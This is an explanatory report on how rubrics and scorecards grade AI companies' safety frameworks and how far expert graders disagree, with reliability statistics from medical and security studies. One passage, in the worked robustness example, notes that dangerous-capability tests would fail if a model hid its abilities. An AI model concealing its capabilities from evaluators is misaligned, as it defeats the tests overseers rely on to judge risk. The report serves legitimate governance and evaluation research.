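# Limitations of multi-criterion rubrics for grading AI safety: subjective criteria, scarce expertise, coarse tiers and equal weights

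## What is a multi-criterion grading rubric, and how is AI safety graded with one?

A grading rubric is a scoring guide for qualities that have no natural unit of measurement, such as how good an essay is or how serious a company's safety policy is. Its designer splits the quality into parts, explains what each part means, and asks people to judge the parts one at a time. Teachers grade essays this way. Since 2023, researchers and non-profit groups have also graded the companies that build the most capable AI systems this way, and have published the results as letter grades or percentages.

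A rubric's criteria are the qualities to be scored, such as how transparent a policy is. A criterion may have indicators, which are narrower questions or pieces of evidence that help determine the score, such as whether the company explains why it chose its danger thresholds. The people who assign the scores are called graders, and the possible scores, such as A to F, are called tiers. Combining the scores into a single overall result, called a composite score, requires weights, which set how much each criterion contributes. If a rubric doesn't state any weights, a plain average of the grades weights every criterion equally. A scorecard is a published side-by-side comparison of the grades several companies received under the same rubric.

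The tiers usually form an ordinal scale, which has an order but no known distance between steps. A B is better than a C and a C is better than a D, but the letters don't show whether the two gaps are the same size. Any set of numbers that keeps the order therefore represents the tiers equally well. Whether the tiers from A to F are written as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 or as 100, 20, 9, 8, 1, 0, the ranking of companies on any one criterion stays the same, but their ranking by average score across several criteria may change.

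### The 2024 rubric

AI safety rubrics usually grade a safety framework, which is a company's published policy for keeping the catastrophic risks of its AI systems acceptable. A typical framework lists the dangers that concern the company, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control over the system. It also describes the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the company will apply if the tests find one, and who in the company ensures that this happens. No universal standard defines "acceptable", so each developer decides for itself.

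The best-known rubric for these documents comes from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. At the time, only four companies had published a framework, and another 13 had promised to publish one by February 2025. The rubric has three categories: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check either of these things. The categories contain seven criteria, which are divided into 21 indicators.

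| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Whether the framework, if followed, would probably keep risks acceptable | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Whether it allows for uncertainty | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard the commitments are to meet | Difficulty, competence, resources |
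| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the company is to keep them | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether the staff responsible have the means to act | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review, implementation audits |

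A grader judges a framework's credibility by three indicators. The first is causal pathways, the reasoning that links the company's threat scenarios, thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. The second is evidence for those links, ideally from experiments or case studies, although Alaga and colleagues concede that such evidence will often not exist yet. The third is agreement among experts, which counts for less because experts may be biased. The grader then settles on one letter grade, without a formula for combining the indicators. A framework that matches the rest of the industry and follows every currently recommended practice could still deserve a poor grade for credibility if those practices are inadequate for the risk.

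The rubric has six tiers, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Each tier has a short description of how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues recommend a separate grade for each of the seven criteria. They think grading all 21 indicators would often take too long and a single overall grade would hide too much.

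They also suggest three ways of organising the grading. In a survey, independent experts (preferably more than 20) grade each criterion, and the organisers report the average. A Delphi study starts with the same survey, but the participants then read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may change their grades. In an audit, the graders get access to confidential documents and key staff, which helps most with criteria that are hard to judge from published text, such as compliance and empowerment. Alaga and colleagues grade only five hypothetical frameworks, to illustrate the format.

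They end with six limitations of their own design:

- Grades may not turn into useful advice, because the rubric contains no sample commitments and so gives a sense of what to improve without showing how.
- The criteria are hard to measure objectively, so different graders may give the same framework different scores.
- Some criteria require expertise in AI safety and governance, and few people have it.
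- The list of criteria is probably incomplete, since the understanding of what makes a framework good is still immature.
- Graders may struggle to tell the six tiers apart, above all in the middle of the scale.
- The rubric does not weight its criteria, although they are unlikely to matter equally: a framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else would deserve no praise.

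This report covers four of these limitations: subjective criteria, scarce expertise, tiers that are hard to tell apart, and equal weights. They are harder to fix than the missing advice and missing criteria, which are gaps in the text of one rubric that a later version could fill. Alaga and colleagues describe the subjectivity as partly a feature, because nobody can yet specify precisely what a high-quality framework contains, and the dependence on experts as seemingly unavoidable. Graders also face these problems with other rubrics, including those that people have used to grade AI companies.

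### Three published scorecards

The earliest of the three scorecards dates from the week before the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. On 27 October the government published 42 recommended practices for AI companies, in nine categories, and six leading companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the practices. The 15-member team, led from Cambridge, gave 2 points where a policy met a practice, 1 where it possibly did and 0 where it failed. At least two members, not all 15, judged each policy against each practice.

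The maximum score was 84 points. The team converted each company's total to a percentage and then to a letter grade, with an A starting at 90%, a B at 80%, and so on down to an E at 50% and an F for anything lower. Anthropic came first with 82%, a B. Google DeepMind and Microsoft, with 75% each, and OpenAI, with 74%, all got Cs. Amazon got an E with 58%, and Meta got an F with 48%.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but the figure is a share of points. A company gets 69 of the 84 points, or 82%, if it clearly meets 34 practices and maybe meets one more. It gets the same score if it clearly meets 27 and maybe meets the other 15. These two companies would look quite different to a regulator, but they tie because the team counted a "maybe" as exactly half of a "yes", which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. The team put the spreadsheet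 online so that readers could enter other scores and see how the totals change. They also found that every company met one practice on the government's list, conducting research to advance AI safety, and took this as a hint that its wording was too broad.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, used a far more detailed rubric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are much narrower than "credibility" or "robustness", and each comes with a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area of danger, for example as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks.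 Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

Each criterion receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are uneven because Stelling and colleagues hold that distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinctions in the middle of the range. They weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance and grouped them under four dimensions that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained.

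The overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%. Readers can check more of this scorecard than of others, because the team published quotations and reasons with the score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Its scope is narrow, though. A company scores well by writing down commitments, even if they are bad ones or it doesn't keep them. SaferAI is also in an awkward position as a grader, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

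SaferAI has scored companies in several rounds. The first, in 2024, used all the documents that companies had made public. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a round with 65 criteria, SaferAI was grading only the frameworks. It has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026, so the percentages above describe older documents. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a policy from May 2025 that the company replaced in February 2026.

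The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year, and the latest edition, the fourth, is from July 2026. It assesses nine companies on much more than their safety frameworks. It has six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. These domains contain 37 indicators, including scores on safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers and the newly added military use.

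The institute's staff first collected evidence on every indicator, up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They sent this evidence in grading sheets to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance. Each expert gave every company one letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise, so a domain grade can rest on fewer than seven opinions. The domains are therefore the rubric's criteria, and the 37 indicators serve only as evidence. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one expert may care mostly about a company's benchmark results and another about its military contracts, and both preferences affect the company's grade for current harms.

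Each letter grade corresponds to a number on the scale American universities use: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains with equal weight, so governance, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The individual experts' grades remain confidential.

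The index and the SaferAI scores are not fully independent. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and its own panel did only the grading. Agreement between the two in that domain is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Even so, they rank some companies differently overall. The graders for both scorecards and the 2023 review worked from what companies chose to disclose, so none of the three is an audit in Alaga and colleagues' sense. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

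### Why the grades matter

Alaga and colleagues expected grades to work mainly through reputation. Many AI companies want the public to see them as responsible, so they might improve after a poor grade or compete for a good one. Independent grades could also expose "safety washing", where a company presents its framework as better than it is.

The grades reach people outside the field. Axios reported which companies had risen, fallen or failed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Its complaint is about the choice of criteria, and any company with a low grade can make that complaint when the criteria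 rest on judgement.

There is much less evidence that grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 index and from a D to a D+, and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework. That fits the theory, but nothing shows that the index caused the improvement. Public grading was also evidently not enough to hold the four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems came close to a danger threshold. According to the same edition, all four have weakened or dropped those pledges.

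Legislation makes the frameworks, and so the ability to judge them well, more important. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

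That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), commits signatories to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework and giving the EU's AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of confirming it. At least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market, they must also reassess whether the framework's measures are adequate to the risks and whether the company has adhered to the framework. These two questions are close to the first two categories of the 2024 rubric, possibly because Markus Anderljung, who wrote the rubric with two others, was also a vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the code. An official deciding whether a framework is "state-of-the-art" faces much the same task as a grader deciding whether it is credible.

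California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write a framework, implement it, and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, according to the bill summary hosted by the news organisation CalMatters. The state enacted the bill on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

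## How much do expert graders disagree about safety?

Researchers measure how subjective a rubric is by having several people grade the same items independently and comparing the grades. This gives the rubric's inter-rater reliability, which is how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Most published measurements come from fields other than the grading of AI companies. Doctors grading chatbots' replies to patients disagreed with each other a great deal, and so did security analysts grading software flaws.

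### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure, percent agreement, is the share of items to which two graders gave the same grade. Suppose two people grade 20 safety frameworks. Both give a C to 11 of them and a D to 3. On three of the other six, the first grader gives a C and the second a D, and on the remaining three the grades are reversed. They agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%.

That sounds respectable, but each of them gave 14 Cs and 6 Ds. If they had handed out those grades at random, both would have given a C to 49% of the frameworks (0.7 × 0.7) and a D to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed 58% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

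kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa works poorly when nearly all the grades are the same. In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning* (2026), two people scored AI-written feedback for science students. They agreed on 89 to 100% of the scores, depending on the quality being scored, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88. For several qualities, they couldn't calculate kappa because the scores hardly varied. If two graders give every company an F, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero. AI safety graders could easily run into this problem, since Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies either 0% or 10% for their plans to discover unknown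 kinds of risk.

Plain kappa also counts every mismatch equally, whether it is a B against a C or an A against an F. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives larger gaps more weight. With the common quadratic weights, the weight of a disagreement is the square of the number of steps between the two grades. On a six-tier scale, that is 1 for neighbouring tiers, 4 for two steps, and 25 for an A against an F.

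Plain and weighted kappa can differ widely. Suppose two graders use only B, C and D and agree on 14 of 20 frameworks (four Bs, six Cs and four Ds), and neither is stricter overall. If four of their six mismatches are between B and C and two are between C and D, plain kappa is 0.53 and weighted kappa is 0.73. If all six are between B and D, plain kappa rises slightly to 0.55, but weighted kappa drops to 0.14. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI safety papers, pairs percent agreement with quadratically weighted kappa for scores of 0, 1 and 2. The weights treat the tiers as equally far apart, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee.

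For numerical scores from several graders, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items themselves:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + residual variance)

Grader variance comes from steady differences in severity, such as one person scoring everything lower than another. Residual variance is everything else, such as one grader's dislike of one framework. An ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation reflects the items and 73% reflects the graders and other noise. Researchers usually report one ICC for a single grader's scores and a higher one for the panel's average, because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks. Both ICCs also depend on how much the items differ, so the same graders will have a higher ICC on a mixture of excellent and terrible frameworks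 than on a set of similar ones.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, compares the observed disagreement with the amount that would result from shuffling all the grades and dealing them out again:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It works with any number of graders, with ordinal scales, and when graders skip items. For the 20 frameworks in the first example, it is 0.30, almost the same as kappa.

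Alpha can also fall well below zero. If one grader gives ten frameworks a B and another gives all ten a D, alpha is about −0.9, because the graders never agree, while shuffled grades would sometimes match. A consistent difference in severity can therefore make alpha negative even when the graders don't rank the frameworks in opposite orders.

Researchers use conventional cut-offs to put these numbers into words:

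| Statistic | Usual labels | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect | Landis and Koch, 1977 |
| ICC | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent | Cicchetti, 1994 |
| Alpha | Below 0.67 too low to draw conclusions from, 0.67–0.79 acceptable, 0.80 and above good | Krippendorff, 2004 |

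The labels for agreement scores are less informative than the scores themselves. A kappa of 0.30 is labelled "fair" and an ICC of 0.30 is labelled "poor", although both describe graders who agree only a little.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how far experts agree about the safety of individual AI responses. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered 90 messages each. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model wrote each one, producing 8,640 scores.

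Every point on the psychiatrists' five-point scales had an anchor, a written description of what the score meant. For severity of potential harm, a 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely and a 5 meant no foreseeable harm. Before grading, the three psychiatrists also spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed.

They still agreed very little:

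| Factor | ICC, one grader | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
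| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every single-grader ICC is in the "poor" range, and every alpha is well below 0.67. The two harm factors, the nearest thing here to a safety grade, are among the three least reliable. The psychiatrists were probably recording one overall impression of risk twice, since their scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914.

The worst result was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the AI's limits and recommends professional help when the user needs it. Psychiatrist A's average was 3.82 and psychiatrist C's was 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. That rate was only slightly higher, at 96%, among the replies that A gave a 4, so it is weak evidence that the two clashed directly over those replies.

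C's severity is enough to explain the negative alpha. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. That is true of the psychiatrists' overall levels, but the ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which means that their scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together from reply to reply.

C gave the lowest scores for boundaries, empathy and actionability but the highest for both harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78 on average, so adding a fixed number of points to all of C's scores would not make the three graders agree. Jafari and colleagues' rubric defines a 5 as no harm, so if C used the scale as written, C thought the replies were safer than the other two did. Jafari and colleagues, however, take the high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

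The three psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lay from the average of the three. It was 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The six replies with the most disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), but it is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

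After the scoring, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A said they first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't, even if they were of little therapeutic use. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. C stressed how much users differ in culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know those circumstances, C wanted replies to include an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

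Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies and that averaging the scores produces a number none of the three graders would defend. The interviews fit the scores well, but people who explain their scores afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were. The rubric also explains some of the disagreement. Its anchor for a 2 on boundaries was "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep meets only half of that description, and it doesn't fit the anchor for a 3 either, which requires a partial disclaimer. C's low scores could come from a philosophy about AI or from a literal reading of the anchors, and the two have different remedies.

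The panel also had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't represent the profession. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and more panels are needed before anyone generalises from it.

### The same result in diabetes care

A second study reached almost the same numbers with different doctors. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes specialists in the UK and a chatbot answered the same patients' questions about glucose readings. Three of the specialists then scored each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They weren't told who had written each answer, and they didn't score their own.

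For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for one grader and 0.529 for the average of three. For the psychiatrists, with all eight factors pooled, it was 0.269 and 0.525. Guo and colleagues call 0.272 "fair", while Jafari and colleagues call 0.269 "poor".

Doctors in this study agreed least about clinical accuracy, which had a single-grader ICC of 0.087, and most about empathy and actionability, at 0.324. Guo and colleagues attribute the modest agreement to the difficulty of judging complex written answers. They also point out that safety judgements depend on local prescribing rules and on how cautious a doctor is. Of the 23 written comments that specialists attached to safety warnings, 15 concerned whether a patient was heavy enough to qualify for a type of diabetes drug under National Health Service rules.

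The ICC may be lower for accuracy than for empathy partly because accuracy scores varied less between answers. The chatbot's answers scored much higher than the doctors' for empathy (4.37 against 3.30) but only moderately higher for accuracy (4.40 against 3.84). For overall quality, the ICC was 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the doctors', both well below the 0.272 for the two groups together. Much of the graders' agreement was therefore that the chatbot's answers were better. The specialists correctly identified whether the chatbot or a doctor had written the answer in 81% of the ratings.

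The chatbot clearly scored higher than the doctors overall, even though the ratings had low reliability. Its average was 0.78 points higher on the five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.87. Each side's average was based on 432 ratings, enough to cancel out most of the noise in individual ratings. By contrast, a company's grade in one domain of the Future of Life Institute's index is based on at most seven opinions, so less of the noise cancels out.

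### Grading the same thing twice

Each psychiatrist and diabetes specialist scored a given answer only once, so their scores can't show how much of the disagreement came from graders holding different settled views and how much came from graders who would have scored differently on another day. Security analysts have provided evidence on the second source.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the security industry's standard severity score for software flaws, and companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A formula then converts the answers into a number from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five tiers from "none" to "critical". Graders have much less discretion with this method than when they assign a letter grade for credibility.

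Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. They often disagreed. For one flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% said that the attack was local and 40% that it came over a network. Another question, called Scope, is whether exploiting the flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". On all five flaws that the researchers examined for Scope, the participants divided roughly 60 to 40.

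Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated originally, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity tier. Overall, 51 of the 118 repeat scores (43%) changed tier, and the share ranged from 34% to 56% depending on the flaw. Of the 51 changes, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient.

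These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary flaws, because Wunder and colleagues chose cases that experienced analysts had described as troublesome. For the second round, they picked flaws that had divided people more in the first. Two of the four were also security weaknesses that some participants didn't consider proper vulnerabilities. But the participants used CVSS in their work and had access to written definitions of every option. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often they gave the officially correct answer. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read it.

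The study's agreement statistics can also mislead. On a third flaw, about 60% of participants chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network". They were about as divided as in the 60–40 split on Acrobat, yet the agreement coefficient was 0.75, against 0.21 for Acrobat. Most of the difference came from the order of the options. Wunder and colleagues used a coefficient that assumes equally spaced options, and the official list puts "adjacent" right after "network" and "local" one place further on.

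### What the company scorecards disclose

The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, and the methodology of its July 2026 index includes no kappa, ICC, alpha or other measure of how much the grades varied. A reader who sees a C can't tell whether every expert gave a C or half gave an A and half an F, since both average 2.0. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts decide what matters most and keeping the grades consistent, but it doesn't estimate how inconsistent they are.

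Confidentiality reasonably protects experts who criticise powerful companies, but the institute could still publish a reliability statistic. Alpha would give one number per domain without revealing anyone's grade, and it can handle panels where not everyone grades every domain. The number would also help readers compare editions. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions. The panel hardly changed, but the security analysts' second attempts suggest that even the same people might grade the same evidence differently six months later. Averaging reduces this effect, but nobody outside the institute can calculate by how much.

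Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's scores are subjective. They write that the boundary between 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies a checklist. As a safeguard, colleagues reviewed the scores until disagreements were "minimal". Their account of the scoring gives no reliability statistic, and the procedure it describes couldn't have produced one, because measuring reliability requires independent scores. The reviewers started from a colleague's score and reasons, which may well have influenced them. Their final agreement shows that the team could settle on a number, but a second team starting from scratch might have settled on a different one. Outsiders could test this by rescoring a sample of the criteria without looking at the published scores.

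At least one scorecard of AI companies already publishes how often its graders agree. Stanford researchers score how much AI developers disclose about their models, using 100 yes/no indicators such as whether a developer reveals the amount of computing power used in training. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently scored ten developers on every indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, with a kappa of 0.67, or "substantial" agreement. They then settled the 148 disagreements by discussion and gave the companies a chance to object. Agreement was almost the same in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), at 85.3% of 1,400 scores.

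Those are good results for an easy case. Whether a company has published a number is close to a question of fact, yet two trained colleagues on the same team gave different answers about one time in seven in 2023. Credibility and robustness are much harder to judge.

Questions about what companies do fall somewhere in between. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes/no indicators, and chose that format partly to reduce subjectivity. But to score whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, the scorer must still decide what counts as empowering a team. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of their initial disagreements, and they wrote more specific criteria as the disagreements emerged.

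### From chatbot replies to company policies

There are good reasons to expect the psychiatrists' results to carry over to AI safety frameworks. In both cases experts judge abstract qualities on an ordinal scale, and no later test reveals the correct score in time to help. The psychiatrists also had more guidance, with an anchor for every score on every factor, whereas the 2024 rubric describes its six tiers once, in general terms, for all seven criteria. The experts who grade AI companies have at least as much room for principled disagreement. Someone who believes that advanced AI could soon escape human control will probably read the same framework differently from someone who worries mainly about present misuse.

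Other differences point towards better agreement about companies, the most important being that companies vary so much. The institute's overall scores run from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic, and few experts would reverse the order of those two. Suppose a panel's grades contain as much noise as the psychiatrists' scores did, but the true differences between companies are twice as large as those between chatbot replies. Item variance is then four times as large, and the single-grader ICC rises from 0.27 to about 0.60, from "poor" to "good", although the graders are no more consistent than before. The higher ICC would come mainly from the easy comparisons, so it would be little help in judging whether Z.ai, with 0.88, really did better than Alibaba Cloud, with 0.87.

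Psychiatry may also be a field where experts find it unusually hard to agree. Jafari and colleagues cite official trials of psychiatric diagnoses in which clinicians who had met the patients agreed with a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. Graders of companies can spend hours on one document, using evidence that someone else has already organised.

Unlike the psychiatrists, who didn't know which model they were scoring, experts who grade Anthropic or xAI also know whose document they are reading and already have an opinion of the company. If most experts share that opinion, their grades will agree more closely without being any more accurate.

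The evidence gives a rough range. Two colleagues answering yes/no questions about disclosure reached a kappa of 0.67, and a panel that grades credibility from A to F will probably do worse. The doctors' single-grader ICCs of around 0.27 are plausible for companies of similar quality, but too low for a field that includes both the best and the worst. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, and no one has measured either for the 2024 rubric's criteria in the scorecards described here. The expert survey that Alaga and colleagues propose would supply the missing data, as would the first round of their Delphi study if the organisers publish the spread of grades from before the experts read one another's reasons.

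## Why do graders disagree, and what does tighter wording cure?

Suppose an AI company's safety framework makes four commitments. The company will strengthen its safeguards at a warning level set "well below" each danger threshold. It will test every model for dangerous abilities, using both automated tests and experts who try to misuse the model. It will review the framework once a year and "may" ask outsiders to look for weaknesses in it.

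Two competent experts grade this text for robustness, using the four indicators from Alaga and colleagues: adequate safety margins, redundancies, stress testing and revisions.

Two experts can read the same text correctly and grade it differently. One finds a margin, a second testing method and a review date, and sees only the optional stress test as a weakness. That fits a B, which the rubric describes as leaving "only minor areas for improvement". The other objects that "well below" isn't a number, that both kinds of test would fail if the model hid its abilities, that a year is a long time in AI, and that the stress test may never happen. That fits a D, which leaves "major areas for improvement".

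Four causes could produce this gap, and each leaves a different trace once several people have graded several companies:

| Cause | In the example | Sign in the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | "Adequate" has no definition | Grades scatter on that criterion for almost every company, and graders change their own grades when they repeat the task |
| Missing evidence | The company doesn't say how large the margin is | Grades scatter most for companies that disclose little, and move closer once graders see internal documents |
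| Grader habits | One expert may give most frameworks a D | One person's grades are lower than everyone else's, barely differ between criteria, or cluster in the middle |
| Different views of safety | The experts disagree about how fast AI could become dangerous | The same people take the same sides again and again, even after they agree on the wording and the facts |

These signs overlap, and none of them can be seen in a published average. To tell the causes apart, the organisers need each grader's grades and preferably some repeat grading.

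### Gaps that graders fill with guesses

Medical researchers use a tool called RoB 2 to grade the risk that flaws in a clinical trial distorted its result. The grader answers set questions, and an algorithm suggests a grade of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". This is less vague than giving a letter grade for robustness, but the grader still depends on what the trial's report contains.

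*Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) describes grading 49 results from trials of remote therapy for alcohol and drug use. One question was whether anyone had departed from the planned treatment because of the trial. If a report gave no sign of this, the team answered "probably no", which allowed a grade of "low risk". Answering "no information" would have led to "some concerns". Both answers are defensible, so the grade depended on an assumption about what the report left out.

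SaferAI avoids this kind of guessing by grading only what is written in a company's framework. This makes graders more consistent, but it means treating any practice the framework doesn't mention as absent. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong but undocumented practices can therefore score lower than one with weaker but better documented practices.

Companies' vague wording can also cause graders to disagree. Alaga and colleagues point out that two people can interpret an imprecise commitment differently, and they want graders to penalise such imprecision under the transparency criterion. That may encourage clearer frameworks, but graders can't learn from a reworded rubric how far below a threshold a company means by "well below".

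### Severity, bunching and the halo effect

Some graders are consistently harsher than others. British doctors call severe examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, measured the difference in a practical exam taken by 10,145 doctors. Two examiners watched each encounter with a patient and marked it without conferring, so any difference between their marks came from the examiners. Of the variation attributable to candidates, tasks or examiner severity, 87% came from candidates and 12% from severity.

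The share can be much larger. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a communication skills exam in which graders' severity accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability for 10.3%.

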